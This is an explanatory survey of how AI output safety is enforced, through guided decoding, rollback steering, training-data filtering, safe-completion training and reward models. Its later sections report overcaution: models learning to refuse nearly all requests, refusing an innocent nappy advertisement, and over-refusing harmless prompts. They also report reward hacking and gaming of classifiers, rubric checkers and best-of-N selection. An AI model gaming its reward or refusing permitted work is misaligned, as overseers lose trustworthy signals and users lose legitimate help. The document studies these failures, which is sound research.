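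PPLM (2020), an early method, attaches a small classifier to the generator's internal state. At each token it calculates how to change that state to make the text more acceptable, which requires working backward through the large model. Weng and colleagues list it as taking 40 times as long as ordinary generation.

GeDi and DExperts (both 2021) use smaller language models to guide generation. GeDi compares how likely each token is in acceptable and unacceptable text. DExperts favours tokens that are likely under a model trained on non-toxic text and penalises those that are likely under a model trained on toxic text. Both take two to three times as long as unguided generation. FUDGE (also 2021) trains a classifier to predict from a partial text whether the finished text will have the desired property, which directly estimates $V$.

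Reward-augmented decoding, or RAD (2023), also learns from partial texts. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, describe how it works. The developers take texts with known toxicity scores, cut each one off at every possible point, and train a reward model to predict the final score from what remains. Longer pieces count for more because they reveal more about the ending. For a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. During generation, RAD takes the $k$ likeliest candidates and adds a multiple of the predicted reward $\hat r$ to each one's logit:

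$$z(v) = z_{\text{generator}}(v) + \beta\,\hat r(v).$$

This differs from the ideal rule, which would add the logarithm of $V$. If the reward equals the chance of acceptance, $\beta = 2.15$ happens to give the ideal probabilities of 25% and 75% in the example above, while $\beta = 10$ gives token B 99.9%. If the chances of acceptance were instead 0.02 and 0.09, the ideal probabilities would be the same, because only the ratio matters, but RAD with $\beta = 2.15$ would give token B 44%. No single $\beta$ is right at every token, so developers try several values and choose one that balances safety and fluency.

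RAD is also slow because the reward model processes every candidate separately. Troshin and colleagues built a version that reads the text once and scores all the candidates together. When they trained it to imitate the original reward model, it achieved a similar balance of toxicity and fluency. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) credits another method, FaRMA, with reducing the number of reward-model calls.

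#### Using the generator's own representations

SASA does not use a reward model. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, ran about two million human-labelled comments through the generator and fitted a linear boundary between its representations of toxic and non-toxic comments. For each candidate token, SASA measures which side of the boundary the text would fall on, and how far from it, then adjusts the token's probability.

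On Llama-2-7b, the test run took 2.9 hours without guidance, 3.1 hours with SASA and 5.6 hours with RAD. SASA used slightly more memory than RAD (17.3 GB vs. 16.7 GB). Ko and colleagues hadn't optimised any of these runs, and RAD can reuse earlier computations, so optimisation might narrow the time gap.

They then tried prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, sampling 25 continuations of each. Without guidance, Llama-2-7b produced at least one toxic continuation for 97.4% of the prompts. SASA reduced this to 44.7% and RAD to 49.9%. SASA did better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, where the rate fell from 89.2% to 17.1%. Ko and colleagues suggest that such a model's representations contain more information about toxicity. Guidance only makes toxic text less likely, as Troshin and colleagues caution, so an operator would still need to check the output.

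SASA's results also depend on how randomly the generator samples. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) tested it at a temperature of 0.1, where the most likely token gets almost all the probability. The paper took the highest toxicity score among three continuations of each prompt and averaged it over all prompts. For GPT-2 Large, the average was 0.591 without guidance, 0.579 with SASA and 0.134 with RAD, with $\beta$ set to 100 for both methods. SASA's adjustments were too small to overcome the generator's strong preference for one token.

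#### Replacing the generator with a simpler model

SASA learns its boundary from whole comments, so it scores a partial text as if it were finished. Weng and colleagues' method, TRACE, accounts for how the text might continue, but it predicts the continuations with a simpler model, a hidden Markov model trained to imitate the generator. This model assumes that text moves through a series of hidden states, each depending only on the one before. They pair it with a classifier that gives every token in the vocabulary a weight and multiplies the weights of the tokens in a text.

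With these two simplifications, TRACE can compute the chance of acceptance exactly for the simpler model. Most of the calculation runs backward from the end of the text and doesn't depend on what the generator has written, so TRACE can do it in advance. Changing the policy only requires training new token weights, which takes about ten seconds.

With GPT-2 Large, TRACE reduced the share of prompts that led to a toxic continuation from 25.4% to 1.6%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 25.6 to 29.8, compared with 60.0 for GeDi. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, although a very low value can indicate repetition.

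The token weights seriously limit TRACE for anything subtler than insults. "Shoot" has the same weight in a sentence about photography as in a threat, so TRACE seems likely to repeat the false flags that single words cause. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that neural classifiers predict toxicity more accurately than TRACE's token weights do.

The hidden Markov model's predictions can also depend too little on the context. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares "they fired the coach after just one" with "they fired the employee after just one". "Season" and "game" should be much more likely after the first, but the standard model's predictions hardly changed between the two.

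LTLA uses the large generator's internal state to choose the starting point for a simpler model. This lowered the simpler model's next-token perplexity by 60%, but it reduced toxicity only slightly. The average maximum toxicity fell from 0.163 with the standard model to 0.152 with LTLA. This may be because predicting toxicity depends more on individual words than on a subtle understanding of context.

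The table compares running times. The figures for RAD and SASA come from Ko and colleagues' runs on Llama-2-7b, and the others come from detoxification comparisons based on GPT-2, so small differences mean little.

| Method | What it uses to steer | Time (unguided = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Changes to the generator's internal state | 40 |
| GeDi, DExperts | Smaller language models | 2–3 |
| RAD | A reward model trained on partial texts | 1.9 |
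| LTLA | A simpler model that starts from the generator's state | 1.14 |
| TRACE | A simpler model that imitates the generator | 1.1 |
| SASA | A boundary in the generator's representations | 1.07 |

Speed is therefore no longer a strong objection to guidance in general. It is less clear how well these methods would work in a modern chatbot. Ko, Troshin, Saglam and their colleagues all tested continuations of about 20 tokens. Toxicity is also easier to recognise from individual words than, say, dangerous chemistry. Yidou-Weng and colleagues also tried texts of 1,000 tokens, looking 128 tokens ahead, and toxicity still fell with little loss of fluency.

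### When the estimate is wrong

Critics of guidance point out that the estimate of $V$ is worst at the start of an answer, when almost any ending is still possible, yet the early tokens have the most influence on the rest of the answer. StreamGuard has the same problem because its target is essentially $1-V$. Both estimates of $V$ and StreamGuard's forecasts also depend on which model wrote the sample endings.

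Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, train a probe on the generator's own internal state to predict whether its finished answer will be safe. They also change how guidance uses the prediction. Many earlier methods multiply each token's probability by $\exp(\lambda V)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the estimates of $V$ are off by at most $\eta$. In the worst case, the share of probability that ends up on the wrong tokens can be as high as

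$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{\lambda\eta}{2}\right).$$

With errors of up to 0.1, that is about 10% when $\lambda = 2$ and 46% when $\lambda = 10$, because stronger steering magnifies the same errors.

Value-filtered decoding instead removes every token whose estimated $V$ is below a threshold $c$ and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.5 removes token A, and a threshold of 0.1 removes nothing. At 0.5, any error in $V$ smaller than 0.3 makes no difference, because neither 0.2 nor 0.9 would cross the threshold. The filter loses this tolerance for error when many tokens have values close to $c$.

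The system draws several candidates from the generator and takes the first one that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest estimate, so the filter doesn't guarantee that every token meets the threshold.

Einbinder and colleagues also derive a limit on needless interventions, the guided equivalent of false flags. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that the unguided generator answers prompt $x$ safely. Among answers that would have been safe anyway, the share that the filter disturbs is at most

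$$\frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p(x)}{p(x)}\right],$$

where the average is over the prompts behind those safe answers. If the generator is safe 99% of the time on every prompt, the limit is about 1% at $c = 0.5$ and 9% at $c = 0.9$. If it is safe only 80% of the time, the limit at $c = 0.5$ is 25%. A better generator therefore suffers fewer needless interventions at the same threshold.

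The formula assumes that the true $V$ is available, but the system has only an estimate. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold using a separate collection of safe answers. The rate of needless interventions then stayed close to their target.

To test how well the filter copes with errors, the researchers added random noise to the estimates and compared the filter with controlled decoding, which reweights the tokens. Across three datasets and five noise levels, including no noise, the filter produced a higher share of harmless answers in 14 of 15 cases. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, 76% of unguided answers were harmless. The filter raised this to 93.5% without noise and 87.5% with the most noise, while controlled decoding reached 79.5% in both conditions.

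Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the probe's training data and judged whether the final answers were harmless. The results show that guidance can produce answers this model rates as harmless, but a policy team might disagree with some of its ratings. The guarantee on needless interventions has the same weakness, since it covers only answers that the model labels safe.

### Steering only after a flag

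Guidance can also make answers worse. When Ko and colleagues combined SASA with a ban on 403 words, the average maximum toxicity on the provocative prompts fell from 0.426 to 0.178, but perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7. Because guidance steers every token, it interferes with many answers that would have been acceptable without it.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, found a more extreme case using contrastive decoding, which steers a model away from the predictions of an unsafe one. Applying it to every token at full strength reduced the share of harmful answers from 12.28% to 6.55% but made the answers practically useless. The quality score, the percentage of comparisons with GPT-4o's answers that the guided model won, fell to 0.01.

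The proposed remedy is to steer only when a classifier flags the text. The system holds back the most recent tokens, 40 in the main experiment, while a guard model checks the text. If the guard model flags it, the system deletes those tokens, returns the generator to its earlier state and writes a replacement. It can do this up to five times, and the user never sees the deleted text.

Hu and colleagues compared several ways of writing the replacement. The delay is the average number of tokens the user waits for, including the initial 40.

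| Method after rolling back | Harmful answers | Quality score | Waiting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample again | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Reward-guided decoding | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| Contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Self-critique | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Contrastive decoding gave safer answers when used selectively than when it was always on, and it kept most of their quality. Sampling again helped much less. By the time the guard model flags the output, the prompt and the text already on screen may make another harmful continuation likely, so a new sample often has the same problem.

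For the self-critique, the system prompts the generator to reflect on what it has just written, starting with the words "oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The generator then continues from its own criticism. This works partly because it changes the context, whereas sampling again leaves it unchanged.

But a self-critique of this kind is close to a refusal. The instruction describes the user's request as harmful and the generator's response as possibly inappropriate. If the guard model mistakenly flagged a harmless answer, the user would see it break off into an apology. Some of the improvement in safety may therefore come from refusing more often, and an average quality score could hide the effect on users with innocent requests.

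Going back further also helped more than trying again more often. With a small buffer, extra attempts stopped reducing the harmful rate at around 4.5%. With a larger buffer and a single attempt, the rate fell to about 1%, with a delay of 120 tokens. A larger buffer lets the system return to a point before the answer went wrong, but even users whose answers are never flagged must wait for it to fill.

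Hu and colleagues also tried a version that uses less compute: it rolls back once, then steers the rest of the answer without further checks. With contrastive decoding at full strength, this version lowered the harmful rate to 3.54% and the delay to about 40 tokens. The quality score fell to 45.41, which again suggests that steering should stop once the danger has passed.

### DALL·E 3

In 2023, OpenAI used guidance in its image generator DALL·E 3 when an output was flagged. Early versions drifted toward suggestive content, most noticeably in images of women. The prompts that led to suggestive images included a picnic, a woman with her mouth open in shock, and two men chasing a woman as she ran away. None of these prompts asked for sexual content, so there was no good reason for a prompt filter to block them.

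DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it gradually until an image appears. Classifier guidance adds a push at each step toward images that a classifier is more likely to accept. If $z_t$ is the partly finished image, the direction of each step follows

$$\nabla \log p(z_t\mid \text{accepted}) = \nabla \log p(z_t) + \nabla \log p(\text{accepted}\mid z_t).$$

The same Bayes' rule applies here as for text. The generator supplies the direction that makes the image more realistic, and the classifier the direction that makes it more acceptable.

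OpenAI adapted this method for DALL·E 3. The system first generated an image in the usual way, and a classifier checked it for "racy" content, meaning nudity or sexual content. If the classifier flagged the image, the system submitted the prompt again with a special setting that made the sampling process use the same classifier to steer away from whatever might have caused the flag.

On OpenAI's main test set, the classifier caught 88.1% of racy images and wrongly flagged 10.4% of acceptable ones. The first version had wrongly flagged 22.3% and had caught only one of 64 difficult images, many of which had a small offensive area in an otherwise harmless picture. To catch more of these, OpenAI pasted racy patches into harmless training images, and pasted harmless patches into other images so that the classifier wouldn't just learn to detect pasting. The final version, which examined three overlapping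 parts of each image, caught 50 of the 64.

A false positive rate of 10.4% would be hard to accept in a classifier that blocks images. With guidance, a false flag on a picnic scene only triggers a second generation, and the user gets a somewhat different picnic. This smaller effect on the user may be the best argument for guidance. Guidance works well for images because many different pictures can satisfy the same prompt, but a different answer is less useful to someone who asks about a particular drug interaction.

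When DALL·E 3 launched, OpenAI reported that the rate of unwanted racy or borderline images had dropped to 0.7% on a set of prompts designed to produce them. It didn't report the starting rate or the effect of removing any single component. DALL·E 3 also had new training-data filters, blocklists and automatic rewriting of prompts, so guidance may account for only part of the drop. OpenAI's evaluations also relied on output classifiers. If the classifier that steered the images also graded them, the 0.7% leaves out any racy images it missed.

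More recent image products show a range of approaches, such as the safety training in ChatGPT Images 2.0 and Runway's halting of live video.

### Who can steer a generator

Most guided decoding needs access to the generator's token probabilities. RAD, for example, adjusts the logits of the most likely candidates before the next token is chosen. A company that runs its own model can do this, but a developer who sends prompts to someone else's model may get back only text.

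Saglam and Kalogerias steer the model through its prompt, which doesn't require token probabilities. A language model converts each token of the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. Their method, TIDE, makes small random changes to these embeddings, generates a continuation for each version and has a classifier score the continuations for toxicity. It uses the differences between the scores to estimate which change would reduce toxicity most, makes that change and repeats until the score falls below 0.5. The changed embeddings still correspond to the original words, so the prompt's text stays the same.

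With TIDE, the share of provocative prompts for which GPT-2 Large produced a toxic continuation fell from 63.9% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 4.13 to 5.53. This test favoured TIDE, which had optimised its output against the same classifier used to score it. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore repeated the evaluation with a different classifier, and TIDE still produced less toxic text than the other methods at similar perplexity. TIDE took up to about 9 seconds, compared with about 1 second for RAD. It also requires access to the embeddings, which a text-only service doesn't provide.

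A developer without access to the generator's internals can still use best-of-N sampling, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes as generating several complete answers and choosing the one with the highest reward. If each answer has a 48% chance of being accepted, there is a 93% chance that at least one of four will be. But the developer pays for all four answers, which loses much of the saving that makes guidance attractive.

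Even an operator with full access has to maintain the steering system. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) argues that methods of this kind often add computation, make answers less useful and transfer poorly between models. The faster methods largely solve the computation problem, and selective steering reduces the loss of quality, but poor transfer is harder to fix. SASA's boundary, Einbinder and colleagues' probe and TRACE's simplified model are each built for one generator, and the reward models that Troshin and colleagues use must split text into the same tokens as the generator. When Saglam and Kalogerias tested newer generators, they compared TIDE only with RAD and SASA because the other methods depended on components built for GPT-2.

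Guidance keeps only some of the flexibility of a separate classifier. An operator can change TRACE's policy in seconds, but replacing the generator means training a new simplified model to imitate the replacement.

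## The case for training the generator to follow the policy

Guided decoding corrects the generator's probabilities at every token of every answer. Training-time alignment changes the weights that produce those probabilities, so that the generator follows the policy without that correction. If it works, the generator rarely writes forbidden content, so the classifier flags few answers and the operator discards few.

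Training, like guidance, can leave the user with a useful partial answer where a filter can only block. The effects of training are also stored in the model's weights, unlike those of guidance. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the classifier or guidance, but undoing the training takes further work.

### Filtering the training data

The earliest place a developer can intervene is the training data. For DALL·E 2, the predecessor of DALL·E 3, OpenAI trained classifiers to recognise violent and sexual images and ran them over hundreds of millions of captioned pictures before training the generator. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all the bad images, even though this meant many false flags, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the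 removed images didn't violate the policy.

To see what the filters did, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image model, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The filtered copy produced less graphic content, but its images for the prompt "a ceo" were almost all of men, a stronger skew than in the unfiltered copy. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might also be biased. A false flag on a finished picture blocks only that picture, but a pattern of false flags in the training data affects everything the generator makes afterwards.

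OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight. It trained another classifier to predict whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. If the classifier gave an 80% probability to "unfiltered", that kind of image was $0.8/0.2 = 4$ times as common before filtering, so it counted four times in training. This brought the change in frequency for both "woman" and "man" to within 1%.

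Developers of language models have since taken up the same idea. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without text about dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and dangerous applications. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a less strict version, a small classifier restored harmless documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can usually undo other safeguards.

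But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for instance from a search tool. So a product that reads the web would still need some check on its output.

Filtering has become more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual tokens gave a better trade-off than removing whole documents, and that the method became more effective as models grew. It also found that token filtering could add to the protection from refusal training. The paper still calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because the classifier removes tokens related to a dangerous subject, including some that don't make a model dangerous.

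There is also evidence that very clean data can make later training harder. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), adding toxic text to the pretraining data made the model more toxic before detoxification. After detoxification, though, a model trained with 10% toxic data did better than one trained on clean data. Perhaps a generator that represents toxicity clearly is easier to steer away from it.

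*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes adding regular reflections on safety to pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, the share of attacks that succeeded on one benchmark fell from 9.89% to 1.01%. The paper contrasts this approach with SafeLM, a model built around safer pretraining data. SafeLM refused to help with a nappy advertisement because it concerned children's products.

### Preferences, rules and reasoning

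Most safety training happens after pretraining. In preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model $r$ to their choices, usually by assuming that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 2 means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers replace part of the human judgement with comparisons made by another model, and direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the generator on the pairs themselves.

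A comparison records which answer someone preferred, but not which policy rule decided the choice. The reward model has to infer the policy from examples, as an output classifier does, and can get it wrong in the same ways. For GPT-4, OpenAI developed rule-based rewards, which break the policy into clauses and use a language model to grade answers against them. This makes it easier to see why an answer scored badly and to correct the clause responsible.

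Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, teaches the generator to apply the written policy. The developers put the policy in the prompt and have a reasoning model write its reasoning and an answer. A judge with access to the policy discards the unsafe examples. The developers then train the generator on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so it has to learn the policy well enough to reason from it without seeing it. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that leaving the policy in the prompt would slow every answer, and the model might still miss the relevant instruction.

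It isn't clear how much the generator's reasoning affects whether it refuses or complies. According to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), the generator's internal state at the start of reasoning already strongly predicts which it will do, and the reasoning that follows often has little influence. If that holds generally, a developer who reads a careful discussion of the policy in the reasoning shouldn't assume that the discussion determined the answer.

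### Safe-completion training

Refusal training teaches a model to either answer or decline, which works badly when the user's purpose is unclear. OpenAI gives the example of two questions about an ignition circuit for pyrotechnics that ask for the same information, though one sounds slightly more suspicious. Its model o3 fully answered the innocent-sounding version and flatly refused the other.

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the answer instead of the apparent intent. It begins like deliberative alignment, except that the examples show three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, one reward model scores the answer's safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward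 is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as pointing the user to a safe alternative. With invented scores, the pesticide example might look like this:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity and the synthesis route | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Toxicity only, with a reason for stopping | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

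A reward for safety alone would score the refusal and the partial answer equally, so training would not favor the partial answer, which is more useful.

OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on wrongdoing. The old version forbade anything close to advice or instructions. The new one forbids answers that would meaningfully lower the barrier to harm, so the model may describe car thieves' methods in broad terms but not in usable detail. If the user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should still refuse.

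#### The results

OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one of them using safe-completion training, and gave them about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe as the other model on benign and malicious ones, though slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, its answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a higher one to a refusal with safety advice, the kind this model had learned to write.

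GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

OpenAI then had people compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy and used their own judgement of what was safe.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
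|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test, safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Safety improved modestly and helpfulness improved greatly. Mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled version of that test, safety stayed the same and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

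These are strong results for the policy, but they measure policy violations rather than how often the classifier flags an answer. A general answer about a pathogen shares much of its vocabulary with a dangerous one, so a classifier may flag it where a bare refusal would have passed. Safe-completion training could therefore reduce violations but increase false flags, unless the developer updates the classifier to accept these partial answers.

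#### What followed

Other developers have found that generators can learn the pattern from little data. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reports that 524 prompts were enough for self-harm, a subject on which a flat refusal can do damage. For images, OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 and found far fewer violations in the mode with similar training.

Learning to do it consistently is harder. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that take both images and text, and the GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completions, at an average of only 7.9%. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) gave models matched prompts with the same task but different apparent intents. Models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across the matched prompts, and some changed their response after a minor paraphrase, the fault OpenAI had criticised in o3. Some general answers were also unsafe, so leaving out the details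 isn't always enough.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of post-training work that aims to replace bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method instead steers the generator during sampling, keeping the refusal but making the text around it more constructive. Training and guidance therefore differ less in practice than the two camps suggest.

### What the training aims at

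Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. If $p$ is the original generator and $\pi$ the trained one, the developer maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, p).$$

The KL divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible generator under this objective is

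$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the reason. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*),$$

and since a KL divergence can't be negative, $J$ is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. In the Bayesian reading, which *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) also sets out, the original generator is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

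Suppose the classifier flags 20% of the original generator's answers to a prompt, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag. The formula multiplies the odds of a pass by $\exp(1/\beta)$. The ideal flag rate then falls to 8.4% with $\beta = 1$, 3.3% with $\beta = 0.5$, and about 0.001% with $\beta = 0.1$.

This closely resembles guided decoding. If the reward is the logarithm of the 0-or-1 acceptance score and $\beta$ is 1, $\pi^*$ is exactly the distribution of accepted answers that ideal guidance would produce. Guidance approximates this distribution with an estimate at every token, which adds computation to every answer. After training, the generator runs at its normal speed, but each change of policy requires another training run.

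Training toward this target also teaches the generator the reward's mistakes. A harmful answer that the classifier misses gets as much reward as a harmless one, and with graded scores it may get more. If it scores 0.2 higher than a harmless alternative, training multiplies its odds relative to that alternative by about 1.5 with $\beta = 0.5$ and by about 55 with $\beta = 0.05$. Lowering $\beta$ to eliminate more flags therefore also amplifies these small errors.

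### When the reward is the classifier's score

The main objection to this position is that the most convenient reward is the score of the classifier the operator already uses, and training on that score makes the flag rate poor evidence about violations. Flags will almost certainly fall, because the training optimises for fewer of them. But it also rewards violations the classifier misses and penalises harmless content it wrongly flags, so flags can fall faster than real violations while harmless content disappears.

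Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the general problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, which they called the gold model, and trained generators against imperfect imitations of it. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result, the gold reward rises as the generator moves away from its starting point and then declines. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward follows

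$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, the gold reward peaks at $d \approx 2.7$, and beyond $d \approx 7.4$ the generator is worse than it was before training.

A KL penalty doesn't solve this. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties raised the imperfect reward at a given KL distance but not the true reward, so they are little better than stopping early. Removing the reward model doesn't help either, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits direct preference training.

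#### Losing harmless content

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The generator learned to apologise persistently, and training collapsed. Training against a safety classifier risks a similar failure, in which the generator learns to refuse too often, because a refusal is nearly always safe.

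The Qwen team at Alibaba trained a small generator using the team's guard model as the only reward. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives a safety rate of 99.7% after training, but the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Those refusals were largely unnecessary for safety. When the team added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, the refusal rate was 5.3%, and one of the two outside judges still rated 98.1% of the answers safe. Many of the earlier refusals may still have been appropriate, because most of the test prompts were harmful.

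#### Missing real violations

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested the other half of the objection in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained two generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters against Jev, a commercial classifier that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. A separate guard model, which played no part in the reward, labelled the answers throughout. They counted an answer to a harmful prompt as "passed harm" if the guard model labelled it harmful but Jev confidently passed it.

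In the main run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful answers that Jev missed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. This rate fell in all 11 runs with this reward, and significantly in seven. In most runs, however, it fell more slowly than the rate of harmful answers that Jev caught, so Jev missed a growing share of those that remained. The critics are right that a drop in flags can exaggerate the improvement, but the generator did become safer in these runs.

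The result depended on the form of the reward. When Lee and colleagues rounded Jev's probability to "safe" or "harmful" before using it, passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. A standard benchmark wouldn't have revealed this, because the success rate of its attacks still fell from 28.7% to about 16%.

One possible reason is that a yes-or-no reward carries little information. The training method compares eight answers to the same prompt, and if all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. This happened for 92% of the harmful prompts when the reward was rounded, compared with 70–75% when it was the unrounded probability. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) criticizes guard models more broadly because their scores tend to cluster at the extremes, which gives training a weak signal. A classifier that is adequate for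 blocking can therefore still make a poor reward.

Over-refusal was less predictable. Lee and colleagues also rewarded the generators for not refusing benign prompts. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the Llama model's refusal rate fell from 28.7% to 25.6% in one run and 15.7% in another, while the Qwen model's rose from 17.9% to 47.8% and 76.9%. Adding a reward for helpfulness improved the answers overall, but the Qwen model still refused 70.2% of these requests in one run.

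#### Helpfulness and written rules as rewards

Adding a reward for helpfulness is risky if the reward is the product $h \cdot s$ of the helpfulness and safety scores. When the safety model wrongly passes a harmful answer, $h$ determines how strongly the system favours it, and a detailed harmful answer may look very helpful.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studied the effect in selection, without any training. They sampled up to 256 answers to each prompt, removed those that Llama Guard rejected and chose the one with the highest quality score. With a single sample, a second classifier labelled 9.1% of the chosen answers unsafe. With 256 samples, this rose to 13.4% with one quality model and fell to 6.8% with another. The filter and the answers were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how each quality model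 ranked the unsafe answers that the filter had missed. In the worst case, where every such answer outranks every safe one, a 1% chance of drawing one in a single sample becomes a 63% chance of choosing one from 100 samples.

Written rules don't remove the problem either. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained generators on medical and scientific questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. At intervals, they took the criteria that the checker had newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. In medicine, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak checker, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

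On a separate medical benchmark, the generator trained with the weak checker improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of that gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong checker kept improving. But judges who didn't use the criteria still preferred the original model to the one trained with the strong checker. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, because the criteria mostly rewarded including things. A safety policy that lists only what an answer must avoid could similarly teach a generator to say very little.

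### Measuring with a different judge

Supporters of training reply that the model used to train the generator doesn't have to be the one that grades it. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained some models on data evaluated by GPT-5 mini and others on data evaluated by Qwen 3 32B, then had each evaluator grade the models trained on the other's evaluations. The Qwen team also kept its own guard model out of the final evaluation.

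A developer can apply the same rule to the product by not using the deployed classifier to train the generator. The classifier's flag rate then remains a partly independent measure, and the generator has less opportunity to learn the classifier's particular mistakes.

How much this helps depends on how different the judges are. Jev confidently passed 30 harmful answers in a human-labelled test set, and Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30. If their errors were independent, it would have missed about three. Judges can also disagree widely. The two that graded the Qwen team's generator with the added helpfulness reward rated 86.5% and 98.1% of its answers safe, and neither figure is obviously right. A judge also may not apply the developer's policy at all. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed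 their verdicts when the prompt's definition of safety differed from the one they had learned.

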